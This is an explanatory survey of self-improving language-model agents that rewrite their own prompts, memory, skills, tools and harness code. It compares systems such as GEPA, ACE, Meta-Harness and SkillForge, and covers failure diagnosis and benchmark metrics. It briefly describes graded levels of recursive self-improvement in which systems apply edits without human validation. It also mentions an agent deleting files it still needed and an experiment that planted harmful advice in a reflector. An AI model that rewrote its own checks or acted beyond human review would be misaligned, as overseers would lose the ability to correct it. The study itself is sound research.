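# Self-improving LLM agents that rewrite their own tools, memory and knowledge

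## What an agent can change about itself

A self-improving language-model agent is software that gets better at its tasks by rewriting parts of itself. In one widely studied form, the language model stays fixed while the text and code around it change: its instructions, its notes from earlier work, the facts it can look up, and the functions it can call. A second language model, or the same one in another role, reads the record of what went wrong and writes the changes.

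A large language model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers set during training. The model retains nothing between calls, so anything that must last from one task to the next has to be stored either in the weights or outside the model.

An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. The harness is everything around the model that shapes this work (some authors say "scaffold"). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the company that makes the Claude models, points out that whoever tests an agent tests the harness and the model together. An artifact is one stored, editable part of the harness, and the usual kinds are these:

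- The prompt is the standing instruction text that the model reads at the start of every task.
- Memory holds notes from earlier tasks.
- Knowledge holds facts about the environment, such as the format of a data file or the rules of a software interface.
- A tool is a function the agent can call, with defined inputs and outputs.
- A skill is a written procedure, sometimes with code, that the agent loads when a task calls for it.
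- Control code runs the whole loop: what goes in front of the model, when to retry, when to stop.

Papers separate these parts differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into prompts, memory, tools and control logic, and treats a skill as something that can sit in any of them. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) counts skills as a separate layer alongside tools and memory. One paper's "skill" may therefore be another's "memory", so counts of the kinds of artifact a method edits may not be comparable across papers.

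An agent also has a working state, such as its current plan and the conversation so far, which disappears when the task ends. Revising a plan during a task is therefore ordinary behaviour and does not change the agent itself. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) call an agent self-evolving only if the update comes from experience, the update has a lasting effect on later behaviour, and the system starts some of the exploring or learning itself. They concede that full autonomy is still an aspiration and include weaker cases.

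### Solver and evolver

The solver is the agent that does the tasks. The evolver is the model or agent that reads the solver's records and edits the solver's artifacts. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including all its messages, tool calls, results and errors.

The evolver's instructions can be quite short. *AgentStream* (2026), a study of agents that face a stream of tasks, gives the model one finished session, functions for reading the current prompt and skills, and functions for replacing the whole prompt or memory document. The instructions tell the model to check what exists before writing, keep skills general, avoid duplicating existing content, and stop if nothing needs changing.

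Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, the paper that introduces the A-Evolve framework, give a notation that fits most of these systems. Write the agent as a pair (θ, Sₜ), where θ stands for the weights and Sₜ for all the artifacts at round t. Let τ₁, …, τₜ be the trajectories so far. With the weights held fixed, one round of improvement is:

Δₜ = F(Sₜ, τ₁, …, τₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ with Δₜ applied, if cₜ = 1

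Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ, if cₜ = 0

The evolver F proposes an edit Δₜ, such as adding a tool, patching a note or deleting a stale skill. The original version also lets F change θ. The decision cₜ to accept or reject the edit may come from automated tests or a human reviewer, and the system discards rejected edits. Sₜ is read-only while the solver works, so that engineers can reproduce a run.

### A log reader that breaks

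Lin and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent on a cloud platform that computes routine figures from raw production logs, such as each endpoint's 95th-percentile latency, the response time that 95% of requests to that address stay under. Then a logging update renames a field or moves it into a nested structure, and the next day the agent starts failing. For example, each log line might once have had a field `latency_ms` but now have a field `timing` with `total_ms` inside it.

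A weight update would train the model further on log lines in the new format. That might work, but it is an expensive way to handle one moved field, and it changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. Lin and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses older abilities as it trains on new material. It would also be impossible to tell what had changed by reading the weights afterwards.

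Storing a note takes much less work. After the failure, the system adds a line to memory recording that latency is now under `timing.total_ms`. On every task, the solver then has to retrieve that line at the right moment and write the parsing code again, and it could make a mistake each time. As notes accumulate, the model has to pick out the useful one from hundreds of others.

An agent can fix a parsing failure by repairing the parser, which is one of its tools. The evolver finds that the code assumes an outdated format, writes an adapter function for the new nesting, corrects the stored description of the format and adds regression tests, which check that what used to work still works. The edit goes in only if the tests pass, and from then on the solver only has to call the function. The tests should include last month's logs, because those files still use the old format and users will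 ask about them.

The example favours tools because the format is exact, a program can check the answer, and the same job recurs every day. For a simple rename, a good note would work nearly as well. If the failure had been one of judgement, such as whether to count automated health checks in the latency figure, a line in the prompt might have fixed it, but a better parser could not have.

### Four design choices

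Anyone who builds such a system has to decide what the evolver may edit, what evidence it reads, who or what writes each edit, and how the system accepts it.

Agents have become able to edit more of themselves over time. *HarnessX* (2026) describes early work that edited only the prompt, later work that edited the workflow (which steps run, and how they pass results along), and a recent group that treats the whole harness as editable. According to the paper, editing the workflow brought larger gains than editing the prompt alone. But a wider range of possible edits is harder to search. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for coding agents, lists the obstacles: the kinds of edit are very different, scores are sparse and noisy, trajectories run to millions of tokens (word fragments), and an edit's effect is hard to find in the next round's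 results.

The evolver's evidence may be only a single score, which shows that something failed but not why. A trajectory also includes the error message. Several trajectories are better still, because one failed log query might be a network fault, while ten with the same missing-field error suggest a problem with the format. *DarwinX*, a system that evolves a population of harnesses, uses evidence from failures, a teacher and the agent itself.

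An agent's edits may come from little more than a fixed rule, such as "append every lesson to memory and retrieve the closest match". More often a language model writes them, either the agent's own or another. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* contrasts Self-Harness, in which a model examines its own failure traces and proposes bounded edits, with Meta-Harness, in which a stronger outside optimiser tunes a weaker model's harness.

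Systems differ in how they accept changes. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Ren, 2026) describes the common loop, in which a proposer writes candidate artifacts and selection keeps those that score higher. Some memory systems store every new entry without testing it. *HarnessEvolve* (2026) notes that Self-Harness validates its edits with regression tests, while Agentic Harness Engineering uses "falsifiable contracts", in which an edit comes with a claim that later results can refute.

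The table classifies eight systems by these choices. GEPA and ACE edit instruction text, ReasoningBank and A-Mem edit memory, and the other four can change several kinds of artifact.

| System | What it may edit | Evidence it reads | Who or what writes the edit | How the edit gets in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GEPA | Prompt | Task feedback | Language model | Higher score on sample tasks |
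| ACE | A "playbook" of instructions | The agent's attempts, with reflections on them | Language model in a generate, reflect, curate loop | The curating step |
| ReasoningBank | Memory | Past attempts, which the model judges itself | Language model that distils strategies; a fixed rule stores them | No test |
| A-Mem | Memory | New and existing notes | Language model that reorganises and links notes | No test |
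| *AgentStream*'s evolver | Prompt, memory, skills | One finished session | Language model with read and write functions | The model's own judgement |
| Self-Harness | Harness, in bounded edits | Its own failure traces | The solver's own model | Regression tests |
| *DarwinX* | Prompts, tools, skills, control flow | Failures, a teacher, the agent itself | Search over a population, with recombination | Must extend what the agent solves without regressions |
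| A-Evolve | Knowledge, skills, tools, tests | Batches of trajectories | Separate evolver agent | Checks on syntax and format, and a run in isolation |

A single-artifact method can edit only one kind of artifact, while a unified evolver can choose among several. In the case of the renamed log field, a memory-only method can only write a note, even if the trajectories clearly point to the parser. A unified evolver can repair the parser, but it can also edit the wrong component, or fix one component in a way that stops it working with another. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) warns that a local improvement can leave overall performance unchanged when it makes components incompatible. For example, a rewritten parser might return seconds while the prompt still describes the values as milliseconds.

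### Surveys and early history

Several surveys divide the field in different ways. Gao and colleagues classify methods by what evolves, when, how and where, with "when" separating changes during a task from changes between tasks. Ren and colleagues sort methods first by whether they change the weights or the harness, then sort the harness methods by component. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), a benchmark of changing harnesses, similarly groups its methods into memory-based, prompt-based and code-based. An earlier overview, *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, presents the field as a bridge from static foundation models to agents that keep learning.

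*The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* breaks the process into four stages (diagnose, propose, evaluate, integrate) and grades systems on five levels:

1. Humans make every change.
2. The system proposes changes, and humans validate and apply them.
3. The system proposes, validates and applies changes by itself, with a fixed improvement mechanism.
4. The system also rewrites that mechanism, within a bounded domain.
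5. The same ability carries over to broad and changing domains.

The log reader with a fixed evolver is at level 3. "Recursive self-improvement" starts at level 4, where the evolver is also editable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) concludes that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing new ones, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating improvement.

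*Agentic Evolution*, a Microsoft survey of roughly 300 papers, sorts them by what changes, by the pathway that turns experience into a lasting change, and by the pressure that selects changes. It finds that failures to make changes last are more closely related to the pathway than to what is changed. If that is right, it is important to ask how an edit comes about, not only whether to edit prompts, memory or tools.

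Ren and colleagues trace the history of self-improvement back to well before language models. In the 1980s, Douglas Lenat's EURISKO program generated and modified its own problem-solving rules, though it relied heavily on its user to remove the bad ones. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for rewrites, once it can prove that the rewrite raises its expected future reward. In the notation above, cₜ = 1 requires a proof in the Gödel machine, while current systems require only tests or weaker evidence. In Reflexion (2023), a language-model agent turns its execution errors into written reflections. Automated agent design later searched over workflows, and then over the agent's own code. An earlier example of this kind of search is neural architecture search, which automates the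 design of neural networks.

### The benchmarks and how they count

Three benchmarks or benchmark families recur in this work. AppWorld simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and Venmo, plus two helper apps, with 457 callable functions and about 100 fictitious users. An agent writes Python code to carry out 750 tasks across these apps, and unit tests check the results.

Terminal-Bench gives agents complete technical tasks, such as building a Linux kernel from source or training a machine-learning model, and uses tests to check whether they succeed.

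τ-Bench and its successor τ²-Bench simulate conversations in settings such as retail support and airline booking. One model plays the customer while the agent handles the request.

The evolver also uses grades from such benchmarks as evidence, and they can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a τ²-Bench booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. An evolver that trusted this grade would try to change the harness to discourage such solutions.

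Most results are either pass@1, the share of tasks that the agent solves in one attempt, or pass@k, the share it solves at least once in k attempts. For example, if agent A has a 50% chance of solving each of ten tasks, and agent B always solves five of them and never the other five, both have an expected pass@1 of 50%. With three attempts, A has a 0.5³ = 12.5% chance of failing a given task every time, so its expected pass@3 is 87.5%, while B's is still 50%.

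The two agents need different fixes. A can already do all ten tasks, but unreliably, so an edit that made it fully reliable would raise pass@1 from 50% to 100%, but pass@3 only from 87.5% to 100%. B lacks something it needs for five tasks, perhaps a tool or a fact. For products that must work every time, Anthropic recommends a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

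## Finding out why the agent failed

Before editing anything, an evolver has to decide whether a failure happened by chance or will recur, which artifact caused it (or which one is missing), and whether an edit could fix it. Some systems have a separate stage for each decision. Others give a coding agent the files and let it work out all three.

### Chance, cause and cure

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a framework paper, points out that one failed run can mix random model errors, such as a mistyped search pattern or a single tool timeout, with harness faults that will recur. Suppose the log reader normally fails 5% of its tasks because of timeouts. One failure is then weak evidence of a harness fault, but the chance of three in a row from timeouts alone is about 1 in 8,000. This assumes the failures are independent, which they wouldn't be during an hour-long network outage.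 So the evolver should also rerun some of the tasks later and check whether they still stop at the missing field `latency_ms`.

To find the artifact at fault, the evolver can work backwards from the wrong answer. *HoMe* (Xu, Yu et al., 2026) does this for memory systems, first checking whether the retrieved text contained the needed fact. If it did, the fault lies in answering. If only the stored memory contained the fact, the fault lies in retrieval, and if neither did, it lies in writing the memory. One agent diagnoses each failed case, and another groups the diagnoses by mechanism and puts the largest groups first, which limits the harm from any single mistaken diagnosis. On LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, the resulting edits raised the score from 0.888 to 0.916 and cut the tokens used per question by 59%. Recuris, a memory-only method, also assigns failures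 to parts of memory.

The same check works on the log reader. The raw log line contains the latency under `timing.total_ms`, but the parser's output doesn't, so the parser lost it. If the parser's output had been right and the reported percentile still wrong, the fault would be in the prompt or the model's reasoning. An agent that has no parser and writes new parsing code for every task is missing a tool.

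In real projects, the fault can be almost anywhere. Chen, Wang and colleagues classified about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agent projects in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026). About 45% concerned the harness, and the most common flaws were in control flow, tools and logging. Their system, HarnessFix, links each step of a trajectory to the code or text that governs it, then merges repeated diagnoses into one flaw record before writing a patch. It improved on the starting harnesses by 6.3% to 18.4% across four benchmarks.

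It is harder to judge whether an edit could help, because a flaw in the harness and a limit of the model can cause the same failure. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* describes a useful check in which the evolver compares a passing and a failing trajectory for the same task, taken from separate attempts or from different versions of the harness. For the log reader, an engineer could also put the correct latencies into the parser's output in a failed run and let the agent continue. If the agent then answers correctly, repairing the parser is enough. If the platform has stopped recording latency, no edit to the agent will help, and the evolver should report the problem instead.

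An agent may also fail because the task itself is faulty. *Verifying the Verifiers* presents AutoTriage, a judge that can run code while deciding whether the agent or the task caused the failure. With GPT-5.2 Codex, its agreement with human labels reached 0.833, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human annotators' agreement with one another was 0.929. Weaker models attributed failures to the task too often.

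### What the evolver reads

A bare score is the quickest evidence to read and the least informative. A summary can explain more, but it keeps only what the summariser thought important. For example, the summary "The agent could not parse the log" is accurate but omits the one line that shows where the latency went. A full trajectory includes that line but is far too long for a model to read at once. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found that several earlier text optimisers worked with 100 to 30,000 tokens per step, while a single evaluation of a harness can produce up to 10 million.

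Successful runs are also evidence. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) shows the evolver both correct and incorrect programs, with the results of running them, so that it can identify what to preserve. Its offline method raised pass@1 by an average of 7.6 points over the initial prompt across four programming benchmarks.

### Meta-Harness: searching the whole history

Meta-Harness stores everything and lets the evolver search it:

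1. The system evaluates a few starting harnesses and gives each one a folder with its source code, scores and full traces.
2. The proposer, a coding agent (Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6), searches the folders with ordinary terminal commands such as `grep` and chooses which failures to investigate.
3. It writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file that can change prompts, retrieval, memory and control code.
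4. Harnesses that pass an interface check run on a set of search tasks, and the system stores their code, scores and traces in new folders.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, a final test covers the harnesses with the best trade-offs, for example between accuracy and the amount of context used.

A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The proposer may build on any earlier harness. In the run on Terminal-Bench 2, the proposer read a median of 82 files per round, split about equally between source code and traces.

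On three text-classification datasets, the best harness reached 48.6% accuracy on held-out examples with 11,400 tokens of context, while ACE reached 40.9% with 50,800. In mathematics, a harness that retrieves solved problems raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems by an average of 4.7 points over no retrieval across five models, only one of which the harness search had used. A standard keyword search gave a gain of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench 2, the discovered harness solved 76.4% of tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness from which the search started. The search and the final test used the same 89 tasks, so this last result is weak evidence of performance on new tasks.

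In the logged Terminal-Bench run, the proposer tried to work out why its own edits had lowered the score. Its first two candidates each combined a plausible bug fix with a rewritten prompt, and scores fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer noticed that both candidates shared the prompt change and guessed that the prompt's cleanup instructions were making the agent delete files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the bug fixes, and scored 63.3%. This result fits the guess, but the benchmark is so small that a six-point drop is only about five tasks, so chance may explain part of it. After three more failed attempts, the proposer left the control code alone and added a snapshot of the installed software to the first prompt, which produced the best candidate up to that point.

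Lee and colleagues also tested how much the proposer's reading matters, using text classification. The figures are accuracies on the search tasks.

| What the proposer could read | Median harness | Best harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Adding summaries made almost no difference to the median, while full traces raised it by about 15 points. This is strong evidence for keeping the raw record, but it comes from one domain and one proposer. Other kinds of summary may still work. In HoMe, the agent that edits the harness reads compact diagnoses written by agents that can look up any part of the original record.

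### SkillForge: a fixed sequence of stages

*SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in advance instead. Its agents draft replies to customers of a large cloud provider, and human engineers review the drafts. Each agent follows a skill, which here contains background facts, a decision tree, procedures and descriptions of approved tools.

The *failure analyser* examines each bad reply separately. It checks knowledge, tool use, clarifying questions and style, and rates how serious each problem is. The system then counts the problems across the batch and picks representative cases. The *skill diagnostician* uses these and the current skill to decide which passages are missing, insufficient or incorrect, and writes a plan. The *skill optimiser* carries out the plan with the smallest edits it can, and must trace every change to evidence from the failures.

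One batch had 108 bad replies about storage errors. All 108 had a style problem and 76 had a knowledge problem. The diagnostician put knowledge gaps first, whereas an evolver that went by the counts would have started with style. In one case, a customer asked whether a signed link would open a private file. The agent didn't know that it would, so it asked for unnecessary error codes and sent a long checklist. That one gap caused knowledge, clarification and style problems together. In 21 other cases the agent lacked a suitable tool, such as one for looking up billing data. The optimiser can add a description of such a tool to the skill, but somebody else has to write the code.

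The evaluation used 3,737 tasks from 1,883 support tickets in five product areas. Liu and colleagues sorted the tickets by date, used the first three quarters for three rounds of editing and kept the newest quarter for testing. A language-model judge compared each reply with the human expert's reply; on a sample, it agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time. After three rounds, the share of replies consistent with the expert's rose by 11.0 percentage points for skills written by experts, 9.2 for skills generated from company data and 11.6 for generic skills.

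For the expert-written skills, the three rounds added 4.1, 5.6 and 1.4 points. Tool and style failures kept falling in the second round, but knowledge failures stopped falling after the first. Liu and colleagues explain that experts sometimes gave contradictory answers to similar tickets and often left out their reasoning. The researchers had also deliberately stopped the optimiser from filling the skill with facts about individual cases. They tested the loop only as a whole and did not compare it with a version without the diagnosis stages, but A-Evolve's developers did make such a comparison.

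### How accurately models locate a failure

Automated failure attribution tests diagnosis directly. A model reads the transcript of a failed run and names the step that caused the failure. The Who&When benchmark uses transcripts from systems in which several agents with different roles work together, so the model can also name the responsible agent. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on short transcripts, averaging 9 steps, and long ones, averaging 29.

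| Model | Correct step, short | Correct agent, short | Correct step, long | Correct agent, long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 61.9% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 65.1% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 67.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 61.9% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5 | 50.8% | 66.7% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

On long transcripts, even the best of these models named the wrong step about 60% of the time. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long transcripts, which is too few to rank the models reliably. *ReCast* (2026) reports lower accuracy for GPT-5.6 Luna on the two parts of another benchmark, TraceElephant, at 29% and 16%. Methods built for this task help somewhat. *FALAT* (2026), which searches along the dependencies between steps, reached 46.0% on short transcripts and 29.1% on long ones, compared with 38.8% and 18.9%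 for Claude Sonnet 4, the best plain model in its comparison.

Some of the missing accuracy may be due to information that models encode but don't express in their answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short transcripts, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt.

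Which step is responsible for a failure also depends on the definition. Zheng and colleagues look for the earliest step whose error caused the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces TraceElephant, defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose the log parser returns nothing at step 4, but the agent can still read the raw line until it submits its answer at step 9. The first definition gives step 4 and the second gives step 9. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows one failure to have several responsible steps.

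High scores can also mislead. *Who&When Pro* provides 12,326 failed trajectories, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then injecting one error, so the correct label is certain. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that in two of its agent systems, a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step separately picked out the error in 95% to 100% of runs, evidently because injected errors have recognisable wording. Judges that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on labels from one of these systems scored nearly 100%, then lost 31 to 99 points when they added ordinary reasoning text after the error. On 55 natural failures from another benchmark, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the right step 54.5% of the time, and a word-based classifier only 20%. Anyone choosing a diagnosing model should therefore test it on failures from their own agent.

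All these benchmarks score whether a model identifies the step or agent responsible for a failure, but an evolver has to identify the artifact that needs changing. For example, a model could correctly identify the step where the parser returned nothing, yet wrongly attribute the failure to the prompt rather than the parser.

Rerunning an agent gives better evidence of why it failed than reading its transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a transcript alone can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. They propose freezing the run at an intermediate state, changing only the suspected cause in the agent's visible history, and continuing from there. This requires restoring the state accurately. In one test of 24 states, restored copies of the same state always agreed with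 each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when simulated tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time. Every difference disappeared once the snapshots included the position of the random-number generator, which they had omitted.

### When the diagnosis is wrong

A wrong diagnosis can waste a round of editing or break something that worked. It can also go unnoticed, because scores may rise anyway. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) analysed 145 edits by the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. For each of these edits, the system picked one failed task at random and showed it to a diagnosing model. If the diagnosis guides the edit, the new version should fix that task more often than the agent's other failures. The new versions fixed 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of the others,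 so the paper found no sign that the diagnoses guided the edits.

In the main run, a typical edit fixed about 7 of the 58 tasks and broke about 6. A simulation that kept the system's selection rules but used edits with no effect on average reached a median best score of 0.51, against 0.50 in the real run. Selection alone could therefore explain the whole gain. Newer systems may do better, because the model that diagnosed failures was OpenAI's o1, which is now old, and it was told to suggest general improvements.

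Controlled experiments by He with small models found that feedback can steer edits. With Qwen3-4B, showing the editor the actual failure raised the repair rate for that failure by 20 points compared with showing it a different failure of the same kind. With Phi-4-mini, the gain was 7 points and not statistically significant. Targeted repairs raised overall scores when the instructions contained a planted wrong rule that caused many failures, but lowered them when there was no planted fault, mostly because the repairs rewrote the line that set answer length and format. An evolver therefore needs to be able to decide against making any change.

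A correct diagnosis can greatly help an agent recover from a failure. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of unreliable tools, found that after a tool failure, agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. A short hint naming the problem turned most failures into successes. If the evolver mistook the log reader's missing field for a network fault, it might add a retry rule that would make the agent run the same broken parser several times on every task.

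## Editing only the prompt

The prompt is the simplest thing an evolver can change once it has a diagnosis. The edit is plain text, needs no new code and takes effect on the next task.

Early prompt search with language models relied on scores. APE (2022) has a model propose many instructions for a task and keeps the one that scores best. Promptbreeder (2023) evolves a population of prompts, along with the instructions for mutating them. TextGrad (2024) adds written criticism, which it passes back through the steps of a system much as neural-network training passes back gradients. Training-Free GRPO (2025) adapts a reinforcement-learning method without changing the model's weights. Lin and colleagues class APE's approach as optimisation by fixed rules. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* that, in most of the field, a hand-written program outside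 the model decides which prompt to revise, what to test and when to stop.

### GEPA: keeping several good prompts

Reinforcement learning typically reduces each attempt to a score. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a model the trajectory and any text from the grader, such as compiler errors, and asks it what to change in the prompt.

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) can optimise a system with several prompts, such as one that writes search queries and another that writes the answer. It divides the training tasks into a feedback set, from which it learns, and a selection set, on which it compares candidates. The pool of candidates at first contains only the original system. GEPA then repeats these steps until it has used up its budget of attempts:

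1. It chooses a candidate from the pool and one of that candidate's prompts to edit. The prompts take turns.
2. It runs the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks and records the trajectories, the scores and any written feedback from the grader.
3. A reflection model reads the current prompt and these records, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new version.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same batch and discards it if the score has not risen.
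5. If the score has risen, the new version joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole selection set.

At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The edits can be substantial. In one question-answering system, the original prompt for the second search was only an instruction to produce a query from the question and a summary of the first result. GEPA's version fills most of a page and adds that the second search should look for whatever the first one missed. For example, if the summary covers a small parish but the question asks about the population of the wider region, the query should be about the region.

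For step 1, the obvious choice is the candidate with the best average, but then the search can spend its whole budget refining one approach. GEPA looks at each selection task separately and finds the candidates with the top score on it. It then drops any candidate that another one *dominates*, meaning that the other scores at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The candidates that remain form the Pareto set. Here is an invented example with three prompts and four tasks:

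| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.60 |

A has the top score on tasks 1, 2 and 3. C ties with A on task 3, but A dominates it, so GEPA drops C. B has the worst average of the three, but GEPA keeps it because neither of the others does well on task 4. GEPA then picks the next prompt to edit at random, with each prompt weighted by the number of tasks on which it has the top score, so A has a 3/4 chance and B has a 1/4 chance. A search that kept the two prompts with the best averages would have kept A and C, which both fail task 4, and lost whatever B's instructions get right. With these scores, GEPA would not return B as the final answer, but an edited version of B might keep its strength on task 4 and improve on the other tasks.

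Agrawal and colleagues tested three ways to choose which prompt to edit, using the small open model Qwen3 8B on four benchmarks. Pareto selection raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with about 6 for always editing the best prompt and 5 for keeping the top four.

The main experiment used two benchmarks of competition-style mathematics and one each of multi-step question answering, fact verification, instruction following and privacy-preserving delegation. The baselines included MIPROv2, which searches jointly over instructions and worked examples, and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that updates the model's weights. The figures are averages over all six benchmarks.

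| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, while GEPA's budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051. The paper's claim of "up to 35x fewer" attempts comes from the instruction-following benchmark, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678. But on that benchmark GEPA beat the original prompt by only 1.7 points and GRPO finished slightly below it, so the 35x figure is weak evidence of how the two methods compare when both work. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, GRPO scored 38% and GEPA 32%.

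Merging, which combines the best prompts from separate lines of descent, helped GPT-4.1 Mini a little but cut Qwen3 8B's instruction-following score from 38.6% to 28.2%. Agrawal and colleagues suspect they merged at the wrong time for the smaller model.

Prompts that GEPA optimised using only Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, more than MIPROv2 or TextGrad did by optimising prompts directly on GPT-4.1 Mini. Most of these benchmarks consist of short problems, though, and an agent that makes dozens of tool calls may need a different kind of prompt.

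### ACE: adding entries without rewriting

Every GEPA edit produces a complete new version of a prompt. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that repeated rewriting loses details that agents need. Their example is Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which a model rewrites all its accumulated notes after each task. On AppWorld, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

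ACE stores its instructions as a "playbook" of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier, a short piece of content such as a strategy or a common mistake, and counters for how often it has helped or harmed. Three roles maintain the playbook:

- The *generator* is the solver. It attempts the task with the playbook in its prompt and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
- The *reflector* reads the trajectory and extracts lessons from successes and errors, refining them over as many as five rounds.
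- The *curator* turns the lessons into a few new entries.

Ordinary code, not a language model, then merges the new entries into the playbook. It adds entries with new identifiers at the end and updates existing entries in place. A separate step removes near-duplicates by comparing the entries' meanings numerically. Because no model has to reproduce the whole playbook, a bad response can't erase it.

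For the main AppWorld test, Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 in all three roles, so that a stronger model could not pass its knowledge to a weaker one. They built the playbook from training tasks and tested it on others. Each score is an average across AppWorld's normal and harder test sets and across two measures, the share of tasks completed and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every related task.

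| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Base agent | 42.4% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 46.0% |
| GEPA | 46.4% |
| ACE, reflector sees correct solutions | 59.4% |
| ACE, reflector sees only execution results | 57.2% |

ACE can also update the playbook while working through the test tasks, with each update affecting only later tasks. It scored 56.1% this way, and 59.5% when it started from a playbook built on the training tasks. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9%. With other models the gains over the base agent were often smaller. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, went from 34.6% to 40.5% with a playbook built in advance.

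An ablation supports the argument against rewriting. On the normal test set, ACE with full rewrites raised the average of the two measures from 53.3% to 56.9%, while ACE with small additions raised it to 70.3%. Most of the gain on that set therefore came from storing lessons as small additions instead of full rewrites.

ACE needs trustworthy feedback, which AppWorld provides because code either runs or fails. On FiNER, a task of labelling figures in financial documents, a playbook built in advance with correct answers raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3%, but updating the playbook during the test without correct answers lowered it to 67.3%. Occasional bad lessons did less damage. When Zhang and colleagues told the reflector to give harmful advice at every fifth step, accuracy was still 76.1%, and it fell below the base model's only when the advice was harmful at every step.

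Long playbooks also give the solver more to read. On AppWorld, it took in about 366,000 input tokens per test task with ACE, compared with 169,000 with GEPA's prompt. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, and in a test with GPT-5.1 this discount cut ACE's input bill by 83%. Building the playbook took 39 million input tokens, compared with 204 million for GEPA, although this comparison limited ACE to one pass through the training tasks and one round of reflection. The paper's two counts of attempts are inconsistent (one gives ACE 75% fewer than GEPA, the other 43% more), so the token totals are a better guide.

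The best prompt length probably depends on the task. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which Agrawal and colleagues count as an advantage. Zhang and colleagues accept that question answering of the kind GEPA was tested on often needs only brief instructions, while AppWorld tasks benefit from many small facts about particular apps. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets the search determine the length by evolving both the context and the procedure that writes it. The resulting contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, and the method needed 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE to reach a higher training accuracy.

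### SCOPE: editing during the task

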